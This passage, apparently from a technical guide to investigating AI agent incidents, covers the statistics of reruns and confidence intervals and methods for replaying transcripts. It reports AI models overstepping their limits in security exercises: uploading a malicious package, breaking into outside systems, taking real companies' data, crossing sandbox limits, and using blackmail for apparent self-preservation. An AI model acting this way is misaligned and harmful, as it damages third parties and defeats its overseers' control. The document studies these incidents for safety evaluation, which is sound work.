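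At ordinary temperatures, numerical differences matter much less than sampling. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured their effect on token probabilities across several models and chips. The effect was significant for probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 but negligible for those close to 0 or 1. Rounding is therefore unlikely to make a one-in-a-thousand token common, though it can still change how a session unfolds by altering an earlier choice between tokens with closer probabilities.

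### What a fixed seed can and cannot do

Software makes random draws with a formula that starts from a number called a seed. If the seed, the input and the model's probabilities are the same, the model will produce the same tokens even at temperature 1. If the tool results are also the same, a developer can replay a failure exactly and add more detailed logging to see what each part of the system did. At temperature 0 the seed has no effect, because the model doesn't choose tokens at random.

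Repeating a run with the same seed does not help to estimate how often a failure occurs, because every run repeats the same draw. In the example with a 12% risk of deletion, twenty such runs would show either twenty deletions or none. A single run with a fixed seed is also not enough to judge a change to the prompt. The change alters the probabilities, so the same random number may select a different token, and the failure may disappear by luck.

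Exact replay is also hard to get from commercial services. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* guide promises only "(mostly) deterministic" outputs with a fixed seed. OpenAI also provides a code that changes when it updates its servers' configuration, but Microsoft's *reproducible output* page warns that answers often vary somewhat even when the seed and this code match. Cohere cautions that model updates may stop an old seed from working. In *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a developer on OpenAI's forum complained that the company's newer interface had no seed setting.

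People who run an open model on their own hardware can give each rerun a different seed and record it. They can then estimate the failure rate from separate draws and still replay any run that fails.

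## How many reruns are needed and what they prove

An investigator who can rerun the original task with a fresh seed each time can estimate the failure rate in that situation by counting how many reruns fail. The count has to exclude the original incident, because nobody would have investigated the session if it had gone well.

### Why the reported failure does not count

If every session fails independently with probability p, the probability of at least one failure in N sessions is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, and the expected number of failures is Np. When p is one in a million, ten million sessions will produce ten failures on average, and the chance of at least one is 99.995%. The people affected may post screenshots, and nobody else has anything to report. Ten alarming stories are therefore compatible with a one-in-a-million risk per session, and a reader who doesn't know N can't work out the risk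 from the stories.

Drug regulators face the same problem with side effects that doctors and patients report after a medicine goes on sale. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that regulatory guidance advises against using the rate of such reports to decide how common a side effect is.

Counting the original incident among the reruns can badly distort the result. If twenty reruns all go well, the count is 0 failures in 20. Including the incident would make it 1 in 21, or 4.8%, and a standard 95% interval for the failure rate would start at 0.12%. That seems to rule out a risk of one in a million, but only because the investigator picked a session that had already failed.

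Selection can also make a useless fix look effective. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from research on AI misbehaviour. Researchers write a scenario that threatens to shut a model down, see no misbehaviour, and revise the scenario until some appears. They then remove the threat, and the misbehaviour becomes rarer. Some decline, known as regression to the mean, was likely anyway because they had chosen the version that happened to produce the most misbehaviour. Similarly, ten good sessions after a company rewrites its prompt may have nothing to do with the new prompt, which is another reason to rerun the situation with the old prompt too.

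The investigator should also fix the number of reruns in advance, because stopping at the first failure overestimates the failure rate on average. If the true rate is 10%, dividing one failure by the number of runs it took gives an average estimate of about 26%.

### Estimates and intervals

If k of n reruns fail, the best single estimate of the failure probability is k/n. The binomial formula gives the probability of that result for any true rate p:

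P(k failures in n runs) = C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

C(n, k) is the number of orders in which k failures and n − k good runs can occur. The formula assumes the runs are independent and the grader labels each one correctly.

A 95% confidence interval is calculated by a method whose intervals would contain the true rate in about 95% of repeated experiments. The textbook method takes the estimated failure rate p̂ = k/n, for k failures in n runs, plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). It works poorly for the small samples and low rates typical of incident investigations. After twenty runs with no failures, for example, the standard error is zero and the interval contains only zero, which wrongly implies that failure is impossible.

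Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the method on simulated results with true rates spread evenly from 0 to 1. With 100 results per experiment, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They can miss it far more often when failures are rare. If the true failure rate is 1%, twenty reruns will show no failures 82% of the time, and the interval will then miss the true rate.

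Two other methods avoid this problem. The exact, or Clopper–Pearson, interval covers the failure rates that would not make the observed count too surprising. If the true rate were at the upper end of the interval, a count this low or lower would occur only 2.5% of the time. The Wilson interval is an approximation, roughly equivalent to adding two failures and two good runs to the observed results. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval because exact intervals tend to be wider than necessary.

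| Failures | Estimate | Textbook interval | Wilson interval | Exact interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 0% | 0% to 0% | 0% to 16.1% | 0% to 16.8% |
| 0 of 300 | 0% | 0% to 0% | 0% to 1.3% | 0% to 1.2% |
| 3 of 25 | 12% | −0.7% to 24.7% | 4.2% to 30.0% | 2.5% to 31.2% |

Three failures in 25 runs leave the failure rate very uncertain, but they show that the original failure was not a rare accident in this situation. If the true rate were 0.1%, three or more failures would occur in about two of every million sets of 25 runs. Halving the width of the confidence interval takes about four times as many runs. Estimating a rate near 12% to within 5 percentage points either way would take about 160 runs.

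If none of n runs fails, the upper limit on the failure rate p is about 3/n. This "rule of three" comes from setting the probability that all n runs go well, (1 − p)ⁿ, equal to 5% and solving for p, which gives an exact limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The exact limit is 13.9% for 0 failures in 20 runs (the rule gives 15%) and just under 1% for 0 in 300. These limits are slightly lower than those in the table because they put the whole 5% chance of error at the upper end, while the table's intervals divide it between both ends.

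*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) applies this formula to small medical trials and warns against concluding that a treatment is harmless because no patient in a small trial suffered harm. It also uses the formula to work out how many patients a trial needs. In its example, a cancer drug causes hearing loss in up to 31% of patients, and researchers want to test a second treatment that might prevent it. If seven patients receive both and none loses hearing, the researchers can be 90% confident that the rate with both treatments is below 31%.

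An investigator can plan reruns in the same way. At 95% confidence, ruling out a failure rate of 30% or more takes 9 good runs with no failures. Ruling out 10% takes 29, 1% takes 299, 0.1% takes 2,995, and one in a million takes about three million. Twenty good reruns with no failures therefore rule out a failure that happens nearly every time, but the agent could still fail in one run out of eight.

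### Comparing explanations

An investigator often wants to compare two specific explanations for a failure, such as an accident with a 0.1% probability in this situation and a tendency with a 30% probability. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the rerun results under one explanation divided by their probability under the other. The binomial coefficient C(n, k) appears in both probabilities, so it cancels out.

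- If 0 of 10 reruns fail, the ratio is 0.999¹⁰ / 0.7¹⁰, or about 35 to 1 in favour of the accident.
- If 1 of 10 fails, the ratio is about 12 to 1 in favour of the tendency.
- If 2 of 10 fail, the ratio is (0.3² × 0.7⁸) / (0.001² × 0.999⁸), or about 5,000 to 1 in favour of the tendency.

These ratios are not yet the odds that an explanation is true. For that, the investigator has to multiply them by the prior odds, which are the odds before the reruns:

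posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The original incident belongs in the prior odds. Suppose that 1 session in 1,000 has some feature that raises the risk of failure to 30%, and that the risk in all other sessions is 0.1%. A million sessions will then produce about 300 failures in sessions with the feature and 999 in sessions without it. If the reported failure is a random pick from these, there is a 23% chance that it came from a session with the feature. If only 1 session in 100,000 has the feature, the chance is 0.3%.

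| Sessions with a 30% risk | Before the reruns | After 0 of 10 | After 1 of 10 | After 2 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 23% | 0.8% | 79% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.3% | 0.01% | 3.5% | 94% |

The last four columns give the probability that the incident came from a 30% situation. Two failures in ten reruns are convincing on either assumption, but one failure is not, because its interpretation depends on how common such situations are, which usually nobody knows. In that case, doing more reruns is better than arguing about the prior.

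Considering only two explanations can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Two failures in ten reruns favour a failure rate of 30% over 0.1% by 5,000 to 1, but they favour 30% over 5% by only about 3 to 1. Zero failures in ten favour 0.1% over 5% by less than 2 to 1. Suppose the investigator starts with four possible rates, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 30%, and considers them equally likely. After zero failures in ten, the probability of the 30% rate falls to 1%, but the 5% rate still has a probability of 24%, so ten reruns can distinguish an accident from a frequent failure but not from an occasional one. After two failures in ten, the 0.1% rate is practically ruled out, while the 5% rate again has a probability of 24%.

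The investigator can also allow every failure rate between 0 and 1. If all rates are treated as equally likely at first, then after k failures in n runs their probabilities follow a Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k) distribution. Bowyer and colleagues recommend this method as an alternative to the Wilson interval. After 0 failures in 20 runs, the distribution's mean is 1/22, or about 4.5%. The starting assumption makes a failure rate above 50% as likely as one below 50%, which is too pessimistic for most deployed agents. When there are few or no failures, a different starting assumption can change the answer considerably, so the investigator should report the raw counts too.

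### One situation or many

Rerunning the PocketOS session twenty times would give twenty independent observations of how often the agent deletes the database in that exact situation, but only one observation of how it handles credential errors in general, because all twenty runs would share the same files, prompt and cloud provider. Runs that share a prefix (the opening part of a transcript) have a similar limit. If they all start just after the agent has found a password, they measure how often it misuses the password from that point on, but not how often it would go looking for one.

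Suppose an investigator writes ten different tasks with credential errors and runs each one 30 times. In three tasks the agent deletes data every time, and in the other seven it never does. That makes 90 failures in 300 runs, or 30%. If all 300 runs were independent, the standard error would be 2.6 percentage points and the 95% confidence interval would run from 25% to 35%. But all 30 runs of each task gave the same result, so the investigator effectively has only ten independent observations.

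Clustered standard errors correct for this. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends them for tests in which questions come in related groups. For n runs in total, the formula is equivalent to:

SE = (1/n) √( Σ_c ( Σ_i (y_ic − ȳ) )² )

Here y_ic is 1 if run i of task c failed and 0 otherwise, and ȳ is the overall failure rate. The inner sum adds up the differences between each run of a task and the overall rate. If these differences all have the same sign, their sum is large, and squaring it increases the standard error further. If the runs vary independently, the differences mostly cancel out, and the result is close to the ordinary standard error. In the example, the clustered standard error is 14.5 points, the same as ten independent runs would give, and the interval widens to between 2% and 58%.

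The correction can be large in real tests too. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for clustering tripled the standard error for an Anthropic model, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. The standard error nearly doubled on a mathematics test that repeats the same questions in several languages, but rose by only 10% on another reading test.

Clustered standard errors need a fair number of clusters, however. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations, intervals based on them also missed the true rate too often when data were scarce. For ten tasks with such clear results, it would be better to treat each task as one observation, which gives a Wilson interval of 11% to 60% for 3 of 10. When results within tasks are mixed, a Bayesian model can give each task its own failure rate and estimate how widely those rates vary.

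The clustered formula doesn't work with only one task. The deviations from the average add up to zero, so the formula gives a standard error of zero no matter how little the investigator knows about other tasks, and no statistical correction can substitute for testing them.

### Separating chance from differences between situations

The law of total variance shows how much of the variation in outcomes comes from chance within situations and how much comes from differences between them. Let Y be 1 if a randomly chosen session fails and 0 if it does not, and let p be the elicitation probability in that session's situation. Then:

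Var(Y) = E[p(1 − p)] + Var(p)

E means the average over all situations. The first term is large when the same situation can end in either success or failure, and the second is large when some situations are much riskier than others. The table applies this to the earlier examples: Model A, with a 0.1% risk in every session; Model B, with a 100% risk in 0.1% of sessions; and a third model, with a 30% risk in 1 of every 300 sessions.

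| | Chance within situations | Differences between situations | Chance that a rerun of a failed session also fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.000999 | 0 | 0.1% |
| Third model | 0.000700 | 0.000299 | 30% |
| Model B | 0 | 0.000999 | 100% |

The two terms always add up to 0.000999 because their total depends only on the base rate, which is the same for all three models. An investigator can tell the models apart by rerunning a random sample of failed sessions once each. The fraction that fail again is an estimate of the last column, which equals E[p²]/E[p].

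The split also helps an investigator decide how to use a limited number of runs to estimate the base rate. Testing m situations K times each gives an estimated average with variance (Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)]/K)/m. More reruns shrink only the chance term, while more situations shrink both. In Miller's example, where the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, two runs per situation cut the variance by a third compared with one run, and six cut it by five ninths, but no number of reruns can cut it by more than two thirds.

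Reruns are often worthwhile on ordinary tests of ability. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models that had answered the same questions. In most tests, chance differences between runs added more noise than the choice of questions did. This may not be true of dangerous actions, where a few situations can account for most failures. Wang also criticises the common practice of reporting only how much scores vary between reruns, because this ignores the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

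Running a model at temperature 0 distorts the split between variance from chance and variance between questions. Miller considers a model that answers true-or-false questions, with its probabilities of being right spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 0, every probability above one half becomes 1 and every one below becomes 0. Miller calculates that this removes the variance from chance but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4.

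### The "Hot Mess" study

Hägele and colleagues apply a similar split to a larger question, which is whether capable AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by acting inconsistently. They divide a model's error on each question into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from that average. The main measure, "error-incoherence", is the total variance over all questions divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistakes every time and 1 if its mistakes have no consistent part.

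Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, with at least 30 samples per question. The questions covered graduate-level science, general knowledge and, in multiple-choice form, safety, such as whether the model would accept being disconnected. The models also attempted each of 500 software-repair tasks 30 times. Thirty samples gave stable averages over a whole set of questions, but not necessarily for a single question, because further samples can turn up rare answers.

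Errors became less consistent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions, and this was the clearest result. It also held within individual questions. When the researchers split the answers to each science question at the median amount of reasoning, answers with longer reasoning were about as accurate as the rest, but their errors were less consistent. Model size had mixed effects. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest ones consistency stayed the same or fell, though that trend was noisy. Averaging several answers reduced the variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers.

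Hägele and colleagues concluded in a blog post that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. They did not claim that such accidents would be harmless, but readers can easily mistake the measure for a measure of safety.

The inconsistent share of a model's error, meaning the part due to variance, is high for any occasional failure, even a stable one. In the software tasks, a test that fails with probability p has a total error of p, made up of a bias² of p² and a variance of p(1 − p), so the inconsistent share is 1 − p. A failure that occurs in 10% of runs therefore has an inconsistent share of 90%, although it will recur about once every ten runs and is, for practical purposes, a stable tendency. The share can be above zero even for a model that fails every time. Under one of the study's formulas, a model that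 always chooses at random among three wrong answers gets a third of its error from variance. Similarly, an agent that deletes a database in one run and leaks it in the next is inconsistent, but it causes harm both times.

The measure also leaves out how much error there is. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all its error is inconsistent, but RobertM sees no reason to conclude that it won't pursue harmful goals. One of the study's researchers replied in the comments that this would still be a much better position, because the model's bad behaviour would be less likely to serve the same goal in different sessions. That may reduce the risk of a long-running plan, but the model could still destroy a company's data in a single session.

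Another commenter pointed out that randomness can be part of a good strategy, as in games where a predictable player loses. Varied actions can therefore serve a single goal. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure combines several kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

Critics also question what the experiments show about the models. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the result on reasoning length may come from the questions, because a long chain of reasoning can plausibly lead to more of the available answers than a short one, whichever model produces it. RobertM adds that small models may make consistent errors because they lack ability, rather than because they tend to pursue the wrong goal.

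The researchers agreed that parts of their writing had overstated the implications for safety, revised the blog post, and said that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what they had measured. They still disagree with RobertM, who argues that a deceptive model could look inconsistent but friendly during testing. One of the researchers replied that such a model would consistently produce the same unwanted outcome, which the measure would record as bias. But the measure can record that outcome only if the model pursues it during the tests.

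## Replaying an incident from its transcript

An investigator can only apply statistics to the runs they can produce. Repeating a thirty-hour session that ended in a break-in from the beginning would be slow, might never lead to the same decision, and could harm the same victim again. With a saved transcript, the investigator can instead start from the middle, or change the evidence and see whether the outcome changes. The table lists five protocols in order of distance from the original event.

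| Protocol | What goes in | What the investigator measures | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun from the start | The original task, files, tools and settings | Share of whole sessions that contain the behaviour | Which step made the behaviour likely |
| Resample from just before the act | The transcript up to that point, unchanged | Share of continuations that repeat the act | How often a session would reach that point |
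| Resample after an edit | The same transcript with one piece of evidence changed | Difference the change makes to that share | Whether the same evidence would have mattered earlier in the session |
| Put another model in the same position | The first model's transcript | Share of the second model's continuations that contain the act | Whether the second model would have got into that position |
| Rebuild the task in simulation | A new task with the main features of the old one | Share of complete simulated runs that contain the act | How often such situations arise in real use |

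Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) is a detailed example. Partly because of replays, it revises Anthropic's view of the three security-test incidents the company had disclosed in July. It also covers a fourth incident.

### Four incidents in security exercises

All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. The same outside partner built all the exercises. The prompts wrongly stated that the models had no internet access, and none listed the systems in scope. The incidents spanned seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

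- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 could not break into its practice target. It found a real company with almost the same name, downloaded user records and deleted an account.
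- An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, lost its target when the practice machine shut down after 24 hours. It broke into a neighbouring system that belonged to someone else, and stopped when it recognised a real company's name.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task eight times, but a fault in the harness kept the command from working, and it broke into an outside party's machine.

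Anthropic found the Opus 4.6 incident later than the other incidents and did not resample it. A scan of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe.

### Rerunning from the start

Anthropic did not repeat these sessions in full. A faithful rerun would have needed the same open connection and would have put the same outside systems at risk.

Opus 4.7 mistook the same real company for the fictional target in four separate runs of one exercise, which together came close to an unplanned rerun. A single mistake could have been a slip, but the same mistake in four runs suggests that the exercise tended to lead the model to that company, since the company's and target's names were nearly identical and the model could reach the company's website.

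We can't calculate a failure rate from four failures without knowing the total number of runs. If the exercise ran only four times, the Wilson interval for the rate is 51% to 100%. If it ran forty times, the interval is 4% to 23%. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) does give a total for a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs.

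The four runs may not have been independent either, because each run on live systems can change the situation for later ones. During the attack, Opus 4.7 found accounts with names such as "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI instances had left behind. CTF usually stands for capture-the-flag, so an account from one run could have made the company look like part of the exercise in the next.

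### Resampling from just before the act

To resample, the investigator restores the context from a point shortly before the act, lets the model continue from there many times with the original settings, and has a grader label each continuation. A single-turn continuation needs no working tools, but in a longer one the model will call tools, and real tools could repeat the harm. Anthropic therefore had another Claude model make up the tool results, which might differ from what the real systems would have returned.

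As with the faulty Claude Code sessions, the restored context has to match the context the model had during the incident. In a harness that UK AISI used for security tests, that context did not include the model's earlier reasoning. Many harnesses also compact long sessions, replacing older parts of the context with a summary.

Mythos 5's session was compacted twice. Anthropic paused copies of the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Almost none of its answers before the second compaction acknowledged that they might, but about 40% did immediately afterwards. A replay that restored the full log at that point could therefore have given a misleading result.

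The research model's decision to stop was unlikely, recurring within ten actions in only 5.5% of continuations. How long the attack would otherwise have lasted depends on whether every ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping. If so, the model would have stopped within 100 actions in 43% of cases and within 400 in 90%. But if whatever kept it going at first also kept it going later, the share of continuations that stopped could stay near 5.5% however long the session ran. Anthropic is unsure which is closer to the truth. Longer continuations would help distinguish the two, because independent chances would raise the share to about 11% after twenty actions.

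The mistake behind the attack was much more typical. Earlier in the session, the research model had used about 50,000 tokens to test whether the internet it could reach was real, and had wrongly decided that it was a replica. In replays of this period, the model concluded 75% of the time that its environment was simulated. An investigator who resampled only the ending would have found that stopping was rare and missed how often the model formed the false belief.

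Like any runs that share a prefix, these replays show only what happens after the starting point. Suppose the model loses its target in 2% of sessions, as the research model did, and 90% of those sessions lead to an attack. The risk of an attack per session is then 1.8% (0.02 × 0.9), but resampling from after the loss estimates only the 90%.

Because the investigator works on a copy, they can also interrupt the session with a question without altering the evidence. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.7 whether it had authorisation to access the company's system, the model answered yes 75% of the time. When the researchers then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it did not. The follow-up strongly suggests its own answer, so the concession is weak evidence of what the model would have concluded unprompted.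 In the replayed attack itself, the model raised ownership or permission in its reasoning in only 1.5% of cases.

Resampling can also test whether a stated reason led to an act. *Thought Branches* resamples individual sentences of the reasoning in scenarios where models use blackmail, apparently to preserve themselves. Statements about self-preservation had unusually small effects on what followed.

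### Changing the evidence

If a model acts on a false belief, evidence against that belief should change what it does. To test this, Anthropic edited the transcripts and compared the continuations with those from the unedited versions.

| Model and behaviour | Change to the transcript | Share of continuations |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 acts outside its test environment, from action 67 | None | About 45% |
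| | Signs that the system is real | About 45% |
| Opus 4.7 acts against the real company | None | 69% |
| | Registration record of a years-old business | 67% |
| | Banner on the company's system forbidding access | 23% |
| | Note in the user's turn forbidding access | 0% |
| Research model backs off within ten actions | None | 5.5% |
| | Fictional company name or details | 0% |
| | Neutral text added to its reasoning | 14% |
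| | Text added to its reasoning, stating that the situation is real | 100% |

Mythos 5 often acknowledged evidence that the system was real, but the evidence barely changed its actions. At action 67, where the model was about to commit to uploading the package, editing the transcript to include signs of a real system raised the share of continuations that mentioned this possibility from about 11% to 88%. The edit clearly affected the model's reasoning, but the model proceeded about as often as before, so a false belief that everything was simulated can't fully explain its behavior.

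Mythos 5 did change its actions when Anthropic added a line to a tool result stating that the host was live on the public internet. It never uploaded the package by the original route, and in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to upload it instead. The tendency therefore depended on how much doubt the evidence left, and tool results from real systems rarely include such a statement.

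Opus 4.7 had already written that the company was real, so further evidence of this made no difference. The banner about permission, however, cut the rate of actions against the company from about 69% to 23%. More serious actions, such as changing data or trying to get past a login, fell from 21% to 2%. Most of the remaining actions were reading public pages or user data. A clear list of permitted systems in the original prompt might have prevented this attack, but Anthropic tested warnings only after the model had found the company.

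For the research model, the neutral text is a useful control. Adding it raised the share that backed off from 5.5% to 14%, so inserting text may itself have had some effect. Comparing the statement about realism only with the unedited transcript would attribute all of the change to the statement. The effect here was so large that the control hardly matters, but it could change how we interpret a smaller effect.

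In another edit, Anthropic changed the research model's instructions to say that it could end the task without penalty if a failure in the environment had made the task impossible. When the replay started at the point where the target shut down, the model quit within four turns every time. When it started later, while the model was debating whether the internet was real, the model quit within ten turns in 40% of replays. The exercise's design therefore contributed to this incident. A working way to quit might also have prevented the Opus 4.6 incident, since that model had tried to quit.

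All these percentages depend on what the grader counts. In the editing experiment, Mythos 5 acted outside its test environment in about 45% of continuations from action 67. In a different comparison from the same point, it proceeded with its plan on the next turn about 77% of the time. The two experiments measured different things over continuations of different lengths. Anthropic relied heavily on language models as graders and could not check all their labels by hand, so it has more confidence in differences between versions than in any single rate. A grader that misses a third of the attacks will do so in both versions, unless the edit makes them harder to recognise.

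An idea may matter even if inserting it by hand into a model's reasoning has no effect. *Thought Branches* compares handwritten insertions with on-policy resampling, in which researchers sample until the model itself produces a sentence with the desired meaning. The resampled sentences had larger effects, because the model often ignored or overwrote text that did not fit its own. Changing a tool result avoids part of this problem, since the model did not write the original result either.

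Another option is to edit the summary that compaction produces. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, did this for the UK AISI incident and then let several models resume the task with simulated tools.

### How an agent's earlier steps affect the next one

Anthropic suspected that Mythos 5 kept going partly because it had already started. To test this, researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When the reminder was the last thing in the context, the model stopped in 90% of replays. It stopped in 55% when one of its own turns followed the reminder, 45% when two did and 40% when three did. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and observed the same pattern with Opus 4.7 and the research model.

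The round percentages are consistent with 20 replays per version. If so, the fall from 90% to 40% is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the differences between 55%, 45% and 40% could be. The results would then be better evidence of a sharp drop after the first turn than of a steady decline.

The inserted reminder also creates an unlikely history, because the turns after it come from a session that had no reminder. The edited transcript therefore shows the model receiving the rule and then breaking it up to three times, although it would probably have stopped at once if it had really received the rule then. The 40% figure applies to an agent that has already ignored an instruction, and does not show how quickly a reminder loses its effect in normal use.

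Earlier steps may also affect how a model interprets evidence. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the incident on its own, and the copies judged 79% to come from real systems. In the session, the model clearly treated new results as signs of the real internet in about 1% of its steps, described them as part of a simulation in 72%, and ignored the issue in 27%. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap because the copies had to answer a direct question, but the model's silence in the session accounts for only part of the difference.

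The timing is also consistent with this. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to its plan, up to 88% of its answers to questions that interrupted its work acknowledged possible effects on real systems. By action 250, that share had fallen to about 15%, even though evidence that the systems were real kept growing.

*History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) tested how earlier harmful steps influenced 17 models. Each of 100 short scenarios described three harmful actions, such as buying a leaked exam paper, and then offered two safe and two unsafe next steps. Under a neutral prompt, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 never chose an unsafe step. With one added sentence instructing them to stay consistent with the strategy in the history, they chose unsafe steps in 91% to 98% of scenarios. With the same sentence but a safe history, every model chose unsafe steps in at most 8%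 of scenarios. For these four models, the behaviour required both the harmful history and the instruction.

Some models chose unsafe steps without such an instruction. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did so in 76% of scenarios under the neutral prompt, but the rate fell to 47% when Rodríguez Salgado rearranged the options.

These scenarios differ greatly from a thirty-hour session. The models picked from a list at temperature 0 with reasoning turned off, and the harmful history was described in the user's message rather than included as the model's own turns. The result is therefore little evidence of how strong momentum is in a real agent. But it is a reason to keep the original system prompt in every replay, because a single line about consistency or persistence can determine whether a model continues a harmful course of action.

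### Putting another model in the same position

A developer who has released a newer model will want to know whether it would have acted the same way in the incident. Anthropic gave nine models the three transcripts, cut off just before a harmful decision, and had each model continue for one turn. The table gives the approximate share of continuations in which the model did not go ahead with the harmful action.

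| Transcript | Model that produced it | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 23% | 100% | 85% |
| Research model | Near 0% | Near 0% | 75% |
| Opus 4.7 | 17% | 48% | 82% |

Mythos 5.1 held back fairly consistently. Opus 5 always held back when continuing the Mythos 5 transcript but almost never in another situation, so anyone who replayed only the Mythos 5 transcript would have thought Opus 5 perfectly safe. At the later point where the attack was in progress and the research model had recognised a real company, Mythos 5.1 backed off within ten actions in about 14% of continuations and Opus 5 in none.

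The comparison is slightly unfair to the older models because investigators picked each point after one of them had acted badly there. Some of the newer models' apparent improvement could therefore be regression to the mean. A fairer comparison would also include points where the newer models had acted badly.

The second model also inherits steps it might never have taken. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) describes a stock-trading simulation in which agents had to maximise profits for a fictional hedge fund. Recent models kept to this goal under pressure when they started from the beginning. When researchers had them continue a transcript in which a weaker agent had already drifted from the goal, they often drifted too and did not return to it. Such a replay can make a model look worse than it would be in its own session.

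Replaying a transcript can also make a model look better, if the model rejects the earlier turns as not its own. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) studied prefills, passages that someone else inserts as if the model had written them. They gave models transcripts with inserted harmful actions, then asked the models whether they had written those turns. Claude Opus 4.5 denied writing 88% of them.

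That figure has no control, because the researchers had no genuine transcripts of Opus 4.5 behaving so badly. The model may simply tend to deny responsibility for harmful actions. Wang and colleagues did have a control in a separate test of harmless preferences, such as whether the model preferred independent or blockbuster games. Opus 4.5 identified 9% to 35% of the inserted passages that went against its usual preference, depending on where they appeared, and never disowned an untouched passage. It also often returned to its usual answer without mentioning the insertion, so a replay can suffer from this effect even when the transcript contains no sign of it.

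A model can also deny writing its own work, as Claude Opus 4.6 did with most of its successful transcripts in a set of coding tasks. In another case, the software that reloaded GPT-5.2's messages had added hidden formatting tags, which Opus 4.5 mentioned as a clue. Removing the tags changed the results substantially. An investigator should therefore compare the restored text with the original request character by character, including any parts that a normal viewer hides.

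Anthropic cautions that one turn in another model's transcript does not reliably show how likely the newer models are to behave this way. Starting them at several earlier points in the transcript would give a better idea. If a model behaves much better after producing the last fifty steps itself, the other model's steps probably contributed to the bad behavior.

### Rebuilding the task in simulation

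A rebuilt task lets every model start from the beginning and make its own mistakes. Anthropic created capture-the-flag exercises with a simulated internet, in which the only solution was outside the stated scope. Another language model, acting as an automated auditor, built the environment during each run. A grader then checked for at least one severely harmful act, such as faking an identity, planting malicious software, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system.

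In 150 runs, Mythos 5 committed such an act 82% of the time, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The gap between Mythos 5 and the newer models is far too large to be chance. The 2-point gap between the two newer models isn't evidence of a real difference, since its standard error would be about 5 percentage points even with 150 runs each.

These results correct what the replays suggested about two models. Opus 5 never went ahead in the replay of Mythos 5's transcript, yet nearly a third of its complete runs included a severe act. A full run gives a model many more opportunities to do harm than a single turn does. Opus 4.7 acted against the real company in most replays from the point of discovery, but committed a severe act in only 22% of the rebuilt runs. Those replays started where the temptation was greatest, and the rebuilt exercise offered a different temptation.

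The 82% is not an estimate of how often Mythos 5 would attack someone in an ordinary security exercise. The auditor actively tried to bring out bad behaviour, so Anthropic expects the rates to be higher than in a fixed environment. The auditor also adapts to the model it is testing, so two models may face different pressures in nominally the same scenario. Unlike the original exercises, the rebuilt ones had a stated scope, and breaking a stated rule is not quite the same behaviour as failing to ask about a missing one. In every run with severe harm, the model also correctly treated something about the situation as fake.

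A result of zero also needs checking. Anthropic built a simplified version of another incident, in which OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. None of the eight production models it tested carried out the attack, possibly because the simulation made it too difficult or too obvious. But a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained on tasks that rewarded cheating attacked in 38% of runs, so the attack was possible. The zeros are therefore informative about the other models, at least in this simplified setting.

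Researchers also tried coding tasks unrelated to security that a model could not finish without testing or crossing the limits of its isolated environment. Mythos 5 tried to cross them in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic's chart shows a rate of 70% for Sonnet 4.6, although the company describes Mythos 5 as the most likely to do this. Mythos 5 therefore tries to overstep limits outside hacking exercises too, as do other models. However, none of these rebuilt tasks had a permitted solution. To find out how much that contributed, researchers would have to run the same models on matching tasks that they could finish honestly.

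## Finding which features of the situation bring the behaviour on

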